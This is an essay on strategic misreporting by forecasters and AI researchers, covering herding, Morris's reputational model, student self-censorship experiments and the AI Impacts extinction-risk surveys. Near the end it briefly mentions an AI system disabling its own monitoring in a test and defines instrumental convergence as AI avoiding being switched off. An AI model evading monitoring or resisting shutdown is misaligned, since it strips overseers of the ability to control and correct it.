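Economists can tell herding from sincere deference by comparing forecasts with outcomes. Honest forecasts above the consensus are too high about as often as they are too low. If forecasters herd, their above-consensus forecasts tend to be too low, because they stayed closer to the consensus than their own evidence warranted. If they exaggerate, those forecasts tend to be too high. Smooth forecasts alone are little proof of herding, since honest forecasters with weak evidence also miss most booms and recessions.

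### Do professional forecasters herd?

Some of the evidence that Marinovic and colleagues review is consistent with herding. Inexperienced stock analysts appear to herd more, which makes sense if they still have a reputation to earn, and those with a good record herd less. Other studies find more herding when the future is more uncertain or further off. Jegadeesh and Kim found that share prices react more strongly to recommendations far from the consensus, as one would expect if investors think analysts normally stay close to it and depart only with good reason.

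Several studies that compare forecasts with outcomes find the opposite. Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati checked whether analysts' forecasts above the consensus were as likely to be too high as too low, and did the same for forecasts below it. They concluded that analysts exaggerated their differences from the consensus. Chen and Jiang also found that analysts gave too much weight to their private information, and Zitzewitz found strong exaggeration using a method that controls for what was publicly known when each forecast came out.

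Marinovic and colleagues estimated their own model from 1,318 forecasts of American economic growth that the magazine Business Week published between 1972 and 2004. The forecasts had a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points, against 2.2 for growth itself. The forecasters' private evidence seems to have been so poor that honest forecasts would have varied even less, so the narrow spread is not a sign of herding. The forecasters gave their private evidence a weight of 0.27, twice the 0.13 that honesty would have required. In the fitted model, the desire to win explains nearly all of the extra weight, and the concern for looking skilled is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

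This is fairly good evidence against herding in that survey, but weaker evidence that forecasters exaggerated on purpose, because overconfident people would also give their own evidence too much weight. Marinovic and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that their estimate may be too high if forecasters started from different views of the economy. In *Forecaster Misbehavior*, Broer and Kohlhas find that individual forecasts of American growth and inflation respond too strongly to both private and public information. They consider both overconfidence and a deliberate wish to differ as explanations. Gemmi and Valchev (2023), in *Biased Surveys*, argue that strategic reporting can explain errors that other economists have attributed to psychological biases.

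Differences between employers are harder to explain by overconfidence alone. In *Strategic Bias and Professional Affiliations of Macroeconomic Forecasters*, Ashiya (2007) tested 26 years of annual growth forecasts and found them consistent with the hypothesis that forecasters in industries where publicity matters most make the most extreme and least accurate predictions. The desire for publicity is a more obvious explanation, although overconfident people might choose to work in those industries.

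Studies disagree about how experience affects forecasters. Lamont found that those in the Business Week survey made more radical forecasts as they gained experience, perhaps because they had less to prove. *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (1997) contradicts this with data from a survey run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, and suggests that a difference in method between the surveys may explain the conflict. One difference is that the Philadelphia survey doesn't reveal who made which forecast.

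If publishing forecasters' names leads them to misreport, named and anonymous surveys should give different results. Marinovic and colleagues found that forecasts in the anonymous Philadelphia survey were even more spread out than those in Business Week, which printed names. Printing names could have made forecasters bunch together, but Marinovic and colleagues suggest that forecasters may instead exaggerate more in the anonymous survey, and say the question needs more careful study.

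The comparison also has a practical problem. People in the industry say that forecasters often send the anonymous survey the figure they have already prepared for publication, because preparing another would be a nuisance and the survey's editor might notice the difference. Anonymity protects forecasters who want to be candid, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to be candid. An AI researcher who has often said 10% in public might likewise write 10% on an anonymous form out of habit.

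### An experiment with coloured balls

In a laboratory, the experimenter knows what evidence people have and can see whether they report it. In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022) assigned 94 participants to be reporters or evaluators for 64 rounds. In each round, the computer drew a ball with a coloured shell and a hidden coloured core. The ball was equally likely to come from an informative urn, where the shell and core always matched, or an uninformative urn, where the shell's colour was unrelated to the core's.

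When reporting the shell's colour, the reporter had to say "blue" if it was blue but could say either colour if it was orange. They chose their plan before seeing the shell. The evaluator then saw the report and the core, and estimated the probability that the ball had come from the informative urn. The reporter earned more when this estimate was higher, much as a forecaster gains from seeming to have good evidence.

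When 60% of cores were blue, an orange shell meant that the core was probably orange, and a reporter facing a trusting evaluator did best to be honest. When 80% were blue, a core with an orange shell was still probably blue, so the reporter did better to say "blue". Among experienced participants, reporters chose the honest plan 49% of the time in the first case and 37% in the second. Honesty was less common in the second case, as the theory predicts, but misreporting was slightly more common than honesty even in the first, where honesty could have been an equilibrium.

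About 41% of reporters misreported most of the time in both cases, and 30% were mostly honest in both, which might reflect a dislike of lying. Only 15% switched between honesty and misreporting as the theory predicts. In most of the experiments with biased advisers described earlier, people were more honest than theory predicted. The wish to look competent may therefore tempt people to misreport more than the wish to influence a decision does, but the games differ in too many other ways to be sure.

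When reporters misreported more often, evaluators cared more about whether a "blue" report matched the core. They should have cared less, because the report was then weaker evidence about the urn. Their estimate was 19 percentage points higher after a match than after a mismatch when 60% of cores were blue, and 26 points higher when 80% were. Meloso and colleagues show that evaluators would behave like this if they mistook accuracy for honesty. When computers programmed to assume honest reporting replaced the human evaluators and 60% of cores were blue, reporters did learn to tell the truth.

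### When nobody will see the outcome

Nunnari, one of the experimenters, concludes in Bocconi University's *Why Pundits Can Be Unreliable* that evaluators should judge experts by how accurate they turn out to be. This is impossible for forecasts of human extinction, and the theory suggests that this is a serious problem. Marinovic and colleagues note that if nobody could ever observe the outcome, forecasters in their model who cared only about their reputation would repeat the public consensus.

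To see why, suppose in the coloured-ball example that 60% of cores are blue, the evaluator trusts every report, and nobody opens the ball. Blue shells make up 60% of the informative urn and 50% of the uninformative one, so the evaluator thinks the informative urn is 55% likely after hearing "blue" and 44% likely after hearing "orange". The reporter should therefore say "blue" whichever colour they saw, since an honest "orange" could help them only if the evaluator saw an orange core.

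None of these studies tested forecasts of extinction, so applying their findings to AI researchers is an inference. Without an outcome to check, a researcher's reputation for judgement on this question can rest only on agreement with others, the quality of their reasoning, or their record on shorter-term forecasts. If audiences look at agreement, the researcher gains by moving towards the figure they consider sensible, with no risk of being embarrassed by later events. Good reasoning could make an unusual figure respectable. But because there is no accepted method for calculating the risk, people may judge the argument by its conclusion and decide that someone who arrives at 70%, or at 0.01%, must have reasoned badly.

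A good record on nearer-term questions might make it easier for forecasters to be candid about extinction, because one odd-looking estimate will do less damage to an established reputation. Consistent with this, stock analysts with good records herd less. Some forecasting panels also try other ways of scoring questions that cannot be resolved, and those scores could give their members a more direct incentive to be candid.

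However, when the outcome is never observed, some forecasters can also have a reason to move away from the consensus. In a model by Prendergast and Stole, managers know how good their information is, and they exaggerate it to impress an audience that never learns the truth. A researcher confident of their judgement might do the same with an extinction estimate. Publicity adds to this incentive, since a startling number attracts attention immediately. If cautious and confident researchers answer the same survey, the cautious ones will bunch near the consensus while the confident ones spread out towards 0% and 100%. The median will then mostly reflect the cautious group if that group is larger, and the mean could depend heavily on a few confident researchers.

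## An adviser who fears being taken for an alarmist: Morris's model of political correctness

Someone who warns of a disaster may worry more about looking biased than about being wrong, because a person who always wants strict rules would give the same warning. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) showed that this worry can make an adviser hide a true warning even when the adviser and the regulator want exactly the same thing. Morris's example is a social scientist who is not racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a bad way to fight racism. If the scientist says so, a policymaker will think them more likely to be racist and give less weight to their advice on other subjects.

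### Two kinds of adviser

In the model, a danger is either high or low, and the regulator initially considers the two equally likely. The adviser has evidence that points to the truth with probability *γ*, and says "high" or "low". As in Crawford and Sobel's model, the regulator then sets the strictness of a rule between 0 and 1 and loses the squared distance from the ideal strictness. In this case, the ideal is 1 if the danger is high and 0 if it is low, so the regulator does best by setting the strictness equal to the probability that the danger is high.

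With probability *λ* the adviser is unbiased and wants what the regulator wants. Otherwise the adviser is an alarmist, who wants the strictest possible rule whatever the evidence. The regulator can't tell which type the adviser is. After the decision, everyone sees how high the danger was, and the regulator revises their opinion of the adviser. The regulator then consults the same adviser about a new danger.

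The second consultation is the last, so nobody has a reputation to protect. Unbiased advisers report their evidence honestly and alarmists say "high". A regulator who hears "low" knows that the adviser is unbiased and puts the chance of high danger at 1 − *γ*. A regulator who hears "high" puts it at

(1 − *λ* + *λγ*) / (2 − *λ*)

This rises with *λ*, so a warning has more effect when it comes from someone the regulator trusts. Even a selfless adviser therefore has a reason to protect their reputation in the first consultation.

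### Warnings that cost trust even when they are right

Suppose the evidence is right 80% of the time and 30% of advisers are alarmists who always say "high". If the others are honest, "high" moves the regulator's estimate from 50% to 66%, and "low" moves it to 20%. The regulator starts with a 0.70 chance that the adviser is unbiased, and revises it as follows:

| Adviser says | Danger turns out high | Danger turns out low |
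|---|---|---|
| "High" | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| "Low" | 1 | 1 |

An adviser who correctly warns of high danger loses trust, because alarmists warn every time the danger is high, while honest advisers miss it a fifth of the time. An adviser who wrongly says "low" gains complete trust, because no alarmist says "low" when the danger is high. Morris proves that whenever advice is informative in his model, saying "high" damages the adviser's reputation and saying "low" improves it, whatever happens afterwards.

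An unbiased adviser with worrying evidence thinks there is an 80% chance that the danger is high. If they say "high", they expect the regulator to put the chance that they are unbiased at 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.32, or about 0.58. If they say "low", they expect the regulator to put it at 1.

An audience needs to see the outcome to judge a forecaster's skill, but it can doubt the forecaster's motives as soon as they speak. If nobody ever learned how high the danger was, saying "high" would leave the adviser's reputation at 0.54, slightly worse than 0.58. Morris's argument therefore applies to forecasts of extinction with little change.

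### How much the future has to matter

The adviser also cares about the decision at hand. With worrying evidence, they expect a loss of 0.179 if they say "high" and 0.520 if they say "low", so honesty saves 0.341. It also lowers the expected chance that the regulator thinks them unbiased by 0.415. Let *W* be the value the adviser places on complete trust compared with none, in units where a completely wrong decision costs 1. If each increase in trust is worth the same, they are honest only if

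0.341 ≥ 0.415 *W*

which means *W* can be at most about 0.82. Above that, unbiased advisers say "low" whatever their evidence. Only alarmists then say "high", and they would have said it anyway, so the regulator's estimate stays at 50% after either answer.

In Morris's full model, alarmists also care about their reputations, so they too lose their reason to say "high" once it marks them as alarmists without changing the decision. He proves that if unbiased advisers care enough about the future, their attempts to look different from alarmists are self-defeating, and the first consultation conveys no information.

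The same behaviour would make a poll uninformative. If 1,000 such advisers answered and the unbiased ones were honest, about 860 would say "high" when the danger was high and about 440 when it was low. If the unbiased ones held back by always saying "low", about 300 would say "high" in both cases. Advisers may also be more tempted to hold back in a poll that names them, because each answer has less effect on the decision but can still damage the adviser's reputation.

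It is harder for an adviser to be honest when there are more alarmists. The last column of this table covers an adviser who cares only about the regulator's decisions in the two consultations, not about reputation for its own sake.

| Share of alarmists | Regulator's estimate after "high" | Expected trust after an honest "high" | Highest *W* for honesty | How many times as important the next decision must be to prevent honesty |
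|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75% | 0.83 | 2.1 | 85 |
| 30% | 66% | 0.58 | 0.82 | 22 |
| 50% | 60% | 0.39 | 0.52 | 12 |
| 70% | 55% | 0.22 | 0.38 | 9 |

The figures in the last column are large because even a suspicious regulator gives a warning some weight. In the example with 30% alarmists, an adviser who has honestly said "high" can still move the regulator's estimate to 56% or 64% next time, compared with 80% if the regulator trusted the adviser completely. The adviser may not need to warn anyone next time, in which case the lost trust does no harm.

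A later decision is unlikely to be 22 times as important as one about human extinction, so an adviser who cared only about good policy would probably state a high extinction estimate, at least with numbers like these. They might still keep quiet about a minor problem in one AI system to save their credibility for something worse. Morris notes that his result guarantees silence only when the current decision is relatively unimportant.

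But people also value their reputations for other reasons. Morris mentions political ambition, pay and the hope of being hired again, and his analysis of the first consultation applies to any of them. A researcher who needs a government post or a grant could have a *W* well above 0.82 on any subject, including extinction.

### Audiences that suspect reassurance

The regulator may instead fear advisers who play down danger, perhaps because they work for AI companies. If 30% of advisers always say "low", all the numbers reverse. An honest "low" moves the regulator's estimate only from 50% to 34%. An unbiased adviser who says "low" expects to be thought unbiased with probability 0.58, compared with 1 for saying "high". The adviser loses trust even if the danger turns out to be low. If *W* is above 0.82, an unbiased adviser with reassuring evidence says "high", and the regulator never hears the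 true low estimate.

AI researchers have publicly faced suspicion both of alarmism and of siding with the industry. One who believes the risk of catastrophe is 40% might say 10% to officials wary of alarmists, and one who believes it is 1% might say 5% to campaigners wary of the industry. A survey's average could therefore be too high or too low, depending on which audience most respondents had in mind.

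Honesty can be easier when the audience suspects both kinds of bias. Suppose 15% of advisers always say "high", 15% always say "low" and the rest are unbiased. An adviser with worrying evidence now expects to be thought unbiased with probability 0.73 after saying "high" and 0.54 after saying "low", because biased advisers are wrong more often. If nobody ever sees the outcome, that probability is 0.70 after either answer, so the adviser still gains nothing by lying.

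Morris warns that this depends on there being only two possible answers. With a wider range, he expects answers to cluster in the middle, since an answer at either extreme would suggest bias. A survey that asks for a percentage lets respondents choose such middle answers.

### What students say when others can see

Caution does no harm if speakers merely choose softer words and listeners still understand them. Braghieri (2024), in *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission*, tested whether information is lost. Between 2019 and 2023, 1,699 students at two Californian universities rated their agreement with political statements on a scale from 0 to 10. Some statements were sensitive, such as that the government should pay reparations for slavery. Others, such as that the penny should go out of circulation, served as a comparison.

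A randomly chosen group learned that their answers would be anonymous. The others read that about 200 fellow students would see their individual answers and that the laboratory already had their names. In the last round, the screen also displayed each student's name.

On all eight sensitive statements that appeared in every round, the public group's average was closer to the view that students considered more acceptable on campus. The differences ranged from 0.11 to 0.33 points on the ten-point scale. Most of them could individually be due to chance, but an index of all eight shifted by about 0.13 standard deviations, while the index of comparison statements hardly changed. The later data roughly halved the estimate from Braghieri's 2021 draft, which reported a gap of 0.24 standard deviations based only on the first round.

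Even a small average shift can remove a lot of information if the people with unusual views shift most. In the last round, independents and Republicans moved further than Democrats, so the groups became harder to tell apart. Braghieri measured the loss by testing how well the answers predicted facts he already knew. Given one Democrat and one other student, he could identify the Democrat 82% of the time from the private answers and 75% from the public ones, compared with 50% by guessing. For identifying students who had donated to a charity that supports transgender athletes, the figures were 83% and 73%.

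Orlando, in *Political Opinions Under Pressure*, an article from Braghieri's university, puts the loss at 30% to 50%, measured by mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Even a listener who fully understood how students distort their views would lose this much. Braghieri's theory offers two explanations. The first is pooling, in which students with different views give the same acceptable answer. The second is that students differ in how much they care about their image, so a listener can't tell a candid moderate from a dissenter who has softened their answer.

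Real listeners did worse. Another 656 students tried to predict the answers, and accuracy improved their chance of a $10 bonus. Orlando reports that they tended to take public statements at face value unless the experiment drew their attention to social pressure. But when Braghieri asked students to estimate the private averages, they overestimated how much their peers had shaded their public answers. An earlier group that first saw two examples of public answers alongside the true private average did not make this mistake consistently. Readers of AI risk estimates could also correct too little or too much for social pressure, and they have no such examples to learn from.

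The participants were students giving political opinions, not experts estimating a probability, and their careers did not depend on their answers. The size of the gap is therefore weak evidence of how much AI researchers shade their estimates. But the experiment does show that a modest average shift can coincide with a substantial loss of information, so a small difference between named and anonymous AI estimates would not show that little information was lost.

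### Silence that sustains itself

The economist Glenn Loury made a broader argument about self-censorship in 1994, defining political correctness as an "implicit social convention of restraint on public expression" (quoted by Heterodox Academy). In Morris's summary, a community excludes people who say offensive things, and people who share its values usually want to stay in good standing. Anyone who speaks offensively anyway is therefore less likely to share those values, so listeners have reason to be suspicious, and that suspicion keeps others quiet. In a 1987 paper, Timur Kuran used the term "preference falsification" for publicly expressing a preference one does not hold. It can keep a policy in place that many people privately dislike, because each of them sees only the others' apparent support. *Political Correctness and Elite Prestige* (Hauk and Ortega, 2023) models a related effect,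 in which people with unorthodox views are less likely to express them if their peers stay silent. In a field experiment that Braghieri describes, young men in Saudi Arabia underestimated how many of their peers supported women working outside the home, and married men who learned the true figure became more willing to let their wives take jobs. Similarly, AI researchers who privately put the chance of catastrophe at 30% could go on saying 5% because each thinks the others believe that figure.

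### When a true warning can survive

In Morris's model, advisers cannot prove what evidence they have seen. If they could prove it later, concern for their reputations would encourage honesty, because an alarmist who invented a warning would risk exposure. An AI researcher who reports that a system disabled its own monitoring during a test can publish the logs, but has no such proof of a 20% chance of catastrophe. The fear of looking like an alarmist should therefore distort reports of particular failures less than it distorts estimates of P(doom).

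An adviser with a good record also loses less trust by honestly reporting "high". If the regulator starts out 99% sure that the adviser is unbiased, the expected loss of trust is only 0.02, and the adviser stays honest unless *W* is above about 18. A researcher could earn some of this trust by publicly dismissing exaggerated claims about AI, which an alarmist would be reluctant to do. But newcomers don't have such a record, and a patient alarmist could build one on purpose.

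A longer relationship doesn't guarantee honesty either. Morris shows that in some cases a patient adviser whom the regulator distrusts will hide a warning early on because this earns trust sooner, even though always telling the truth would eventually earn a good reputation.

A regulator might respond by promising not to judge advisers by what they say, or by consulting a different person each time. Unbiased advisers would then have no reason to hold back. But the regulator would no longer learn whom to trust, and alarmists would lose their reason to sometimes admit that a danger is low. Morris finds that judging advisers by their past advice can leave the regulator better or worse off. If the current decision matters more to the regulator than the next one, unbiased advisers can be honest even though they are being judged, and the regulator gains by judging them.

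Some advisers dislike lying enough to give a warning they know nobody will believe. Morris expects this to make it easier to tell unbiased advisers from alarmists. Others benefit from a reputation for bluntness. Rosenblum, Schroeder and Gino (2019), in *Tell It Like It Is*, found that politically incorrect language can make a speaker seem more authentic. A researcher whose followers admire bluntness may lose little by giving cautious officials a very high estimate, or worried colleagues a very low one. But wanting to seem blunt is also a reason to misreport. Someone who thinks the probability is 10% may say 50% because it sounds fearless, and readers who treat a shocking number as proof of candour encourage this.

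## Anonymous surveys of AI researchers

An anonymous survey should solve the problem in Morris's model, because nobody can take an adviser for an alarmist without knowing what that adviser said. AI Impacts has run four large anonymous surveys of AI researchers. But experts can have reasons to shade their answers other than fear of looking like alarmists, and anonymity does less to address those.

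### The questions and the answers

AI Impacts writes to researchers who have published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Its survey had 352 respondents in 2016 and 738 in 2022. In 2023 it expanded from two publication venues to six, and 2,778 of about 20,000 people replied, or 15%. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, describes the method and answers its critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

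The surveys have included two main questions about catastrophe. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that respondents in 2016 gave a probability for each of five possible long-run effects of machines that outperform people at every task. The median answers were 20% for "extremely good", 25% for good on balance, 20% for neutral, 10% for bad on balance and 5% for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Later rounds kept this question and added one about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". By 2023 the added question had three versions, and each respondent saw one at random.

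| What the question asked about | Median 2016 | Median 2022 | Median 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Extinction or similar, caused by future AI advances | not asked | 5% | 5% |
| Extinction or similar, caused by human inability to control AI | not asked | 10% | 10% |
| Extinction or similar, caused by AI advances within 100 years | not asked | not asked | 5% |

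In 2023, 1,321 people answered the general version in the second row, and their mean answer was 16.2%. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* mentions an earlier survey by other researchers that asked a question like the one in the first row and got a lower figure, a median of 2%.

The latest round dates from December 2024, but AI Impacts published the results only in September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio reports that the project sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, of which 1,580 remained after it removed people it had invited by mistake. The general version now had a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. The three versions together had 1,489 answers with a mean of 18.2%, and 51% of the answers were at least 10% and 26% were at least 25%. SMARTmania gives the same median and a mean of 18%.

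A newer, much smaller poll asked a different question. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers in October 2026, and 9.7% expected AI to have an extremely negative effect on humanity in the long run. This figure is the share of researchers who expect that outcome, not the probability they assign to it. It would probably exclude a researcher who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%, since that person thinks a catastrophe is unlikely.

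### What anonymity leaves in place

Respondents to the AI Impacts surveys have little reason to worry about how their answers will look to readers, who see only totals and unnamed answers. Some may still have worried about what the organisers would think, since the organisers write to each researcher individually and pay most of them about $50. AI Impacts says that Katja Grace, one of the organisers, usually recognises a very small fraction of the names. A researcher who knows her might hesitate to write 0% or 90%, but this can't have affected many answers.

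Anonymity does not stop respondents from wanting to influence the headline result. Researchers who remember the publicity for earlier rounds know that a high median will make news, and unlike members of panels that score forecasts, they are paid the same whatever they answer. The people most likely to want a particular headline are presumably those who care most about the subject, and in 2023 only 10.3% of respondents called the social impact of smarter-than-human machines a particular interest. If all of them had added 40 percentage points to their honest answers, the mean would have risen by about 4 points. The median would have risen only if some of those honest answers were 5% or less.

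In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, respondents who had thought about the subject only "a little" or "very little" also gave a median of 5%. They had discussed it a few times at most, so they are unlikely to be campaigners, and their answers are good evidence that activists did not produce the 5%. Their answers are weaker evidence about the risk itself, since a person who has hardly considered a question may write down whatever figure they last heard.

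Selective response is harder to rule out. In the comments on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024), a reader objected that researchers who are unconcerned about AI may not have opened the survey. AI Impacts replied that most of them could not have known what the survey would ask. The 2023 invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress", and extinction first came up on the third page of questions. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. In 2022 Grace tried different logos and affiliations on the invitations, including MIRI's, and saw no systematic difference in who replied, though she says this was not a careful experiment.

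Some groups replied less often. Women took part at about two thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who did their undergraduate studies in Asia also took part less, but they gave higher estimates of extinction or disempowerment, so their lower participation reduced the overall estimate. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. These researchers might expect powerful AI sooner, but they could consider it either more or less dangerous.

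When AI Impacts invited people who had not taken the 2024 survey to explain why, only 12 did. Two of them said, among other reasons, that they wanted to prevent the effects they expected such research to have, such as more attention to long-term risks. Twelve people out of many thousands are too few to show how common this motive is.

The 2023 median could be unchanged even if a fair number of the least concerned researchers dropped out. AI Impacts considers a worst case in which the least concerned 5% of respondents quit early and the next least concerned 5% skipped the extinction question. The true median would then be at about the 45th percentile of the answers received, which was still 5%. The 2024 median is less secure because 49% of the pooled answers were below 10%, so the answer at the 45th percentile must be below 10% too.

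### Wording can do as much as shading

People who saw the version of the question about losing control of AI gave a median of 10%, compared with 5% for the general version. The first figure should not be higher, because losing control is only one of the ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe. The difference is probably not due to chance, because the same gap appeared in both 2022 and 2023. Perhaps mentioning a cause makes the outcome easier to imagine.

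Going from 10% to 5% roughly halves the odds, from 1 to 9 down to 1 to 19. If everyone in a survey halved their odds to sound moderate, a median of 10% would fall to 5.3%, so a change in wording can have about the same effect as misreporting by a whole profession. If they divided their odds by three, as respondents did in the invented survey, the median would fall to 3.6%. Even that drop is too small for anyone to recognise it as misreporting without knowing what another wording would have produced.

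Other differences between versions are not necessarily inconsistencies. In *ai impacts survey december 2023 edition*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant noted that a risk "within 100 years" can be lower than a risk at any time, but found it far-fetched that much of the danger lies more than a century away.

Wording had an even larger effect on the surveys' answers about dates. According to Portfolio, the 2024 respondents gave 2042 as the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. The answer was 2098 when the question was about automating every occupation instead. Researchers have no obvious strategic reason to separate these dates by 56 years.

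Changing the form of the answer can have an even larger effect. AI Impacts describes an experiment in which people first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then stated the risk of extinction as "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. Critics have suggested that survey respondents who write 5% may therefore have a tiny number in mind. AI Impacts replies that such people would write 0% or 1%, and that respondents who have thought hard about the subject give similar or somewhat higher figures.

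That reply seems right about what respondents mean, but the experiment raises a different problem. People whose answers change a million-fold with the format may have had no definite credence before they were asked, so it is hard to say how much they shaded their answers.

### Looking for misreporting in the answers

Every median in the table is 5% or 10%, which suggests that many people answer in round numbers. If so, the median can stay the same for years while opinion changes, then suddenly double. This may have happened between 2023 and 2024, when the median for the general version rose from 5% to 10% but the mean rose by only about two points.

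About 759 of the 1,489 pooled answers were at least 10%. If some 15 of those respondents had written a lower number, the pooled median would have been below 10%, and perhaps as low as 5%. A small minority's slight reluctance to give a two-digit answer could therefore have halved the headline figure.

Answers that cluster at 10% could come from honest rounding or from a wish to sound reasonable. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), which put the general version of the question to 241 models from 33 developers, offers weak evidence that 10% has become a conventional answer. But language models learn from what people write, so they may be repeating published estimates. The 2023 survey's individual answers are open data, so anyone can count how many fall on each round number.

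The 2024 figures count against some cruder kinds of misreporting. Respondents can't all have capped their answers at 10%, because a quarter of the answers were 25% or higher. Nor can every worried respondent have written 100% to pull the average up, because given the mean and the two published shares, at most about 12% of respondents can have written 100%. The figures don't rule out respondents writing 0% to pull the average down, because they don't show how many of the 49% who answered below 10% wrote 0%.

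Honest disagreement can easily produce a large gap between the mean and the median. If researchers' credences are normally distributed in log-odds around a median of 5%, with a standard deviation of 2.4, about two thirds of researchers are between 0.5% and 37%. The mean is then 16%, and 38% of researchers are at 10% or higher. In the 2023 survey, the general version of the question had almost the same mean, and the share at 10% or higher was about 38% or more in every version. But the median and mean would be the same if nine tenths of researchers honestly gave low answers averaging 7.4% and the remaining tenth wrote 95% for effect.

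The gap between the mean and the median shows which answers matter most to each. In the 2024 survey, the quarter of respondents who said 25% or more must have averaged around 50% and accounted for roughly three quarters of the mean. Exaggeration by that group would raise the mean considerably but not change the median, which depends on respondents choosing between 5% and 10%.

Another possible sign of misreporting is a stated probability that doesn't fit the respondent's other answers. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, found the 2023 results contradictory, because anyone who gives extinction a 10% chance ought to be extremely concerned about it. The 2024 results have the same oddity. Portfolio reports that 83% of respondents thought AI helping to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly chosen goals. This may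 be partly because these questions covered only the next thirty years. People may also find it easy to write 10% because their answer has no consequences.

Low estimates may come from unfamiliarity with the arguments for AI risk rather than from caution. A smaller survey was emailed to 1,090 AI researchers, engineers and safety specialists. Only 21% of the 111 respondents had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding being switched off. The respondents least concerned about catastrophe were also the least familiar with such ideas. If they gave low estimates because they hadn't encountered the arguments, those estimates are sincere, and promising them more privacy would not change their answers.

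Worry could also come before familiarity, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. They may spend time with colleagues who regard high estimates as normal, in which case familiarity with the vocabulary would partly reflect which group a respondent wants to fit into. A single survey can't separate these explanations. A pollster could do better by explaining the arguments to a random half of respondents before asking for an estimate, although some might then give the answer they thought the pollster wanted.

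### Questions that hide each person's answer

Survey researchers can ask about embarrassing subjects without learning what any individual thinks. One method, introduced by the statistician Stanley Warner in 1965, is randomised response, in which some answers are left to chance. Suppose a pollster asks 1,200 AI researchers whether they put the risk of catastrophe at 25% or higher. Each rolls a die that nobody else can see, says "yes" if it shows 1, says "no" if it shows 6, and otherwise tells the truth.

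The die should produce about 200 automatic "yes" answers and 200 automatic "no" answers, leaving 800 truthful ones. If 440 people say "yes", about 240 of those answers are truthful, which is 30% of the 800. Nobody can hold a "yes" against the person who gave it, because it may have been automatic.

Now suppose another 1,200 researchers answer the same question directly and only 20% say "yes". The 10-point difference would be an estimate of the share of researchers who hide a "yes" when asked directly. With a margin of error a little under 5 points, the pollster could be fairly sure that some people had shaded their answers. A 3-point difference could easily be due to chance.

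In a list experiment, researchers report how many statements they agree with but not which ones, which hides their individual answers. Half of them receive four statements on unrelated subjects, and the other half receive the same four plus "the risk of an AI catastrophe is at least 25%". If the first group averages 2.1 and the second 2.4, about 30% of researchers agree with the extra statement. The pollster has to choose the four unrelated statements so that hardly anyone agrees with all or none of them, since a count of five or zero would reveal the respondent's view.

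The protection a list experiment gives respondents makes its estimate less precise, because their opinions on the other four statements add noise. If the counts have a standard deviation of about 1, the margin of error is 12 percentage points with 1,200 researchers, and would still be 11 with all 1,489 people who answered the 2024 extinction questions. A pollster would need a far larger sample, or a better set of statements, to detect moderate shading.

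Both methods help only with the fear of exposure. A researcher who wants an alarming headline can say "yes" whatever the roll, or add one to their count. Others may distrust the procedure and say "no" when their roll requires a "yes", which would make the estimate too low. AI Impacts includes neither method in the precautions it lists for its surveys, which mainly concern who replies and how they understand the questions. Adding the die to one version of the extinction question would take little work, and would at least show whether anonymous respondents are still holding back.

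### What a median means when researchers disagree

When AI Impacts released its 2023 results, headlines reported that researchers thought there was a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* notes how uniform the coverage was. But 5% was the median answer, and individual answers can vary widely around a median. In the 2024 survey, almost half the respondents put the chance below 10% and a quarter put it at 25% or more.

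Sceptics can reasonably say that such a median measures nothing. If one group of researchers sees AI as a tool that people will control and puts the risk near 1%, while another sees it as an agent that may escape control and puts the risk near 30%, the median depends on which group is slightly larger. It would jump from one figure to the other if a few people changed sides or a few more from the smaller group replied. AI Impacts concedes that answers this varied must be fairly inaccurate on average, but adds that the group's combined judgement could still be good. That would require the researchers' errors to be largely independent, which is unlikely because they read the same papers and hear the same public estimates.

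AI Impacts' better argument holds even if the median estimate is inaccurate. People have often claimed that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction, which would be a strong reason for the public to relax if it were true. The surveys show it is false. A regulator can learn this from the share of researchers who put the risk above some level, without knowing what the right level is.

This share is also less sensitive than the median to shading and selective response. The next table starts with the 51% of answers in 2024 that were at least 10% and adjusts that figure under two alternative assumptions. The first is that all respondents exaggerated by tripling their odds, so that a stated 25% means a credence of 10%. The second is that researchers with credences of at least 10% were twice as likely to reply as the others.

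| Assumption | Share of the field with a credence of at least 10% |
|---|---|
| Honest answers, typical respondents | 51% |
| Worried researchers twice as likely to reply | 34% |
| Everyone tripled their odds | 26% |
| Both | 15% |

Even in the last row, about one researcher in seven thinks there is at least a 10% chance of a catastrophe. If researchers understated the risk instead, the true share could be higher than 51%. The median is less robust. If everyone had tripled their odds, a stated median of 10% would correspond to a true median of 3.6%, which is below the 5% threshold at which the regulator acts.

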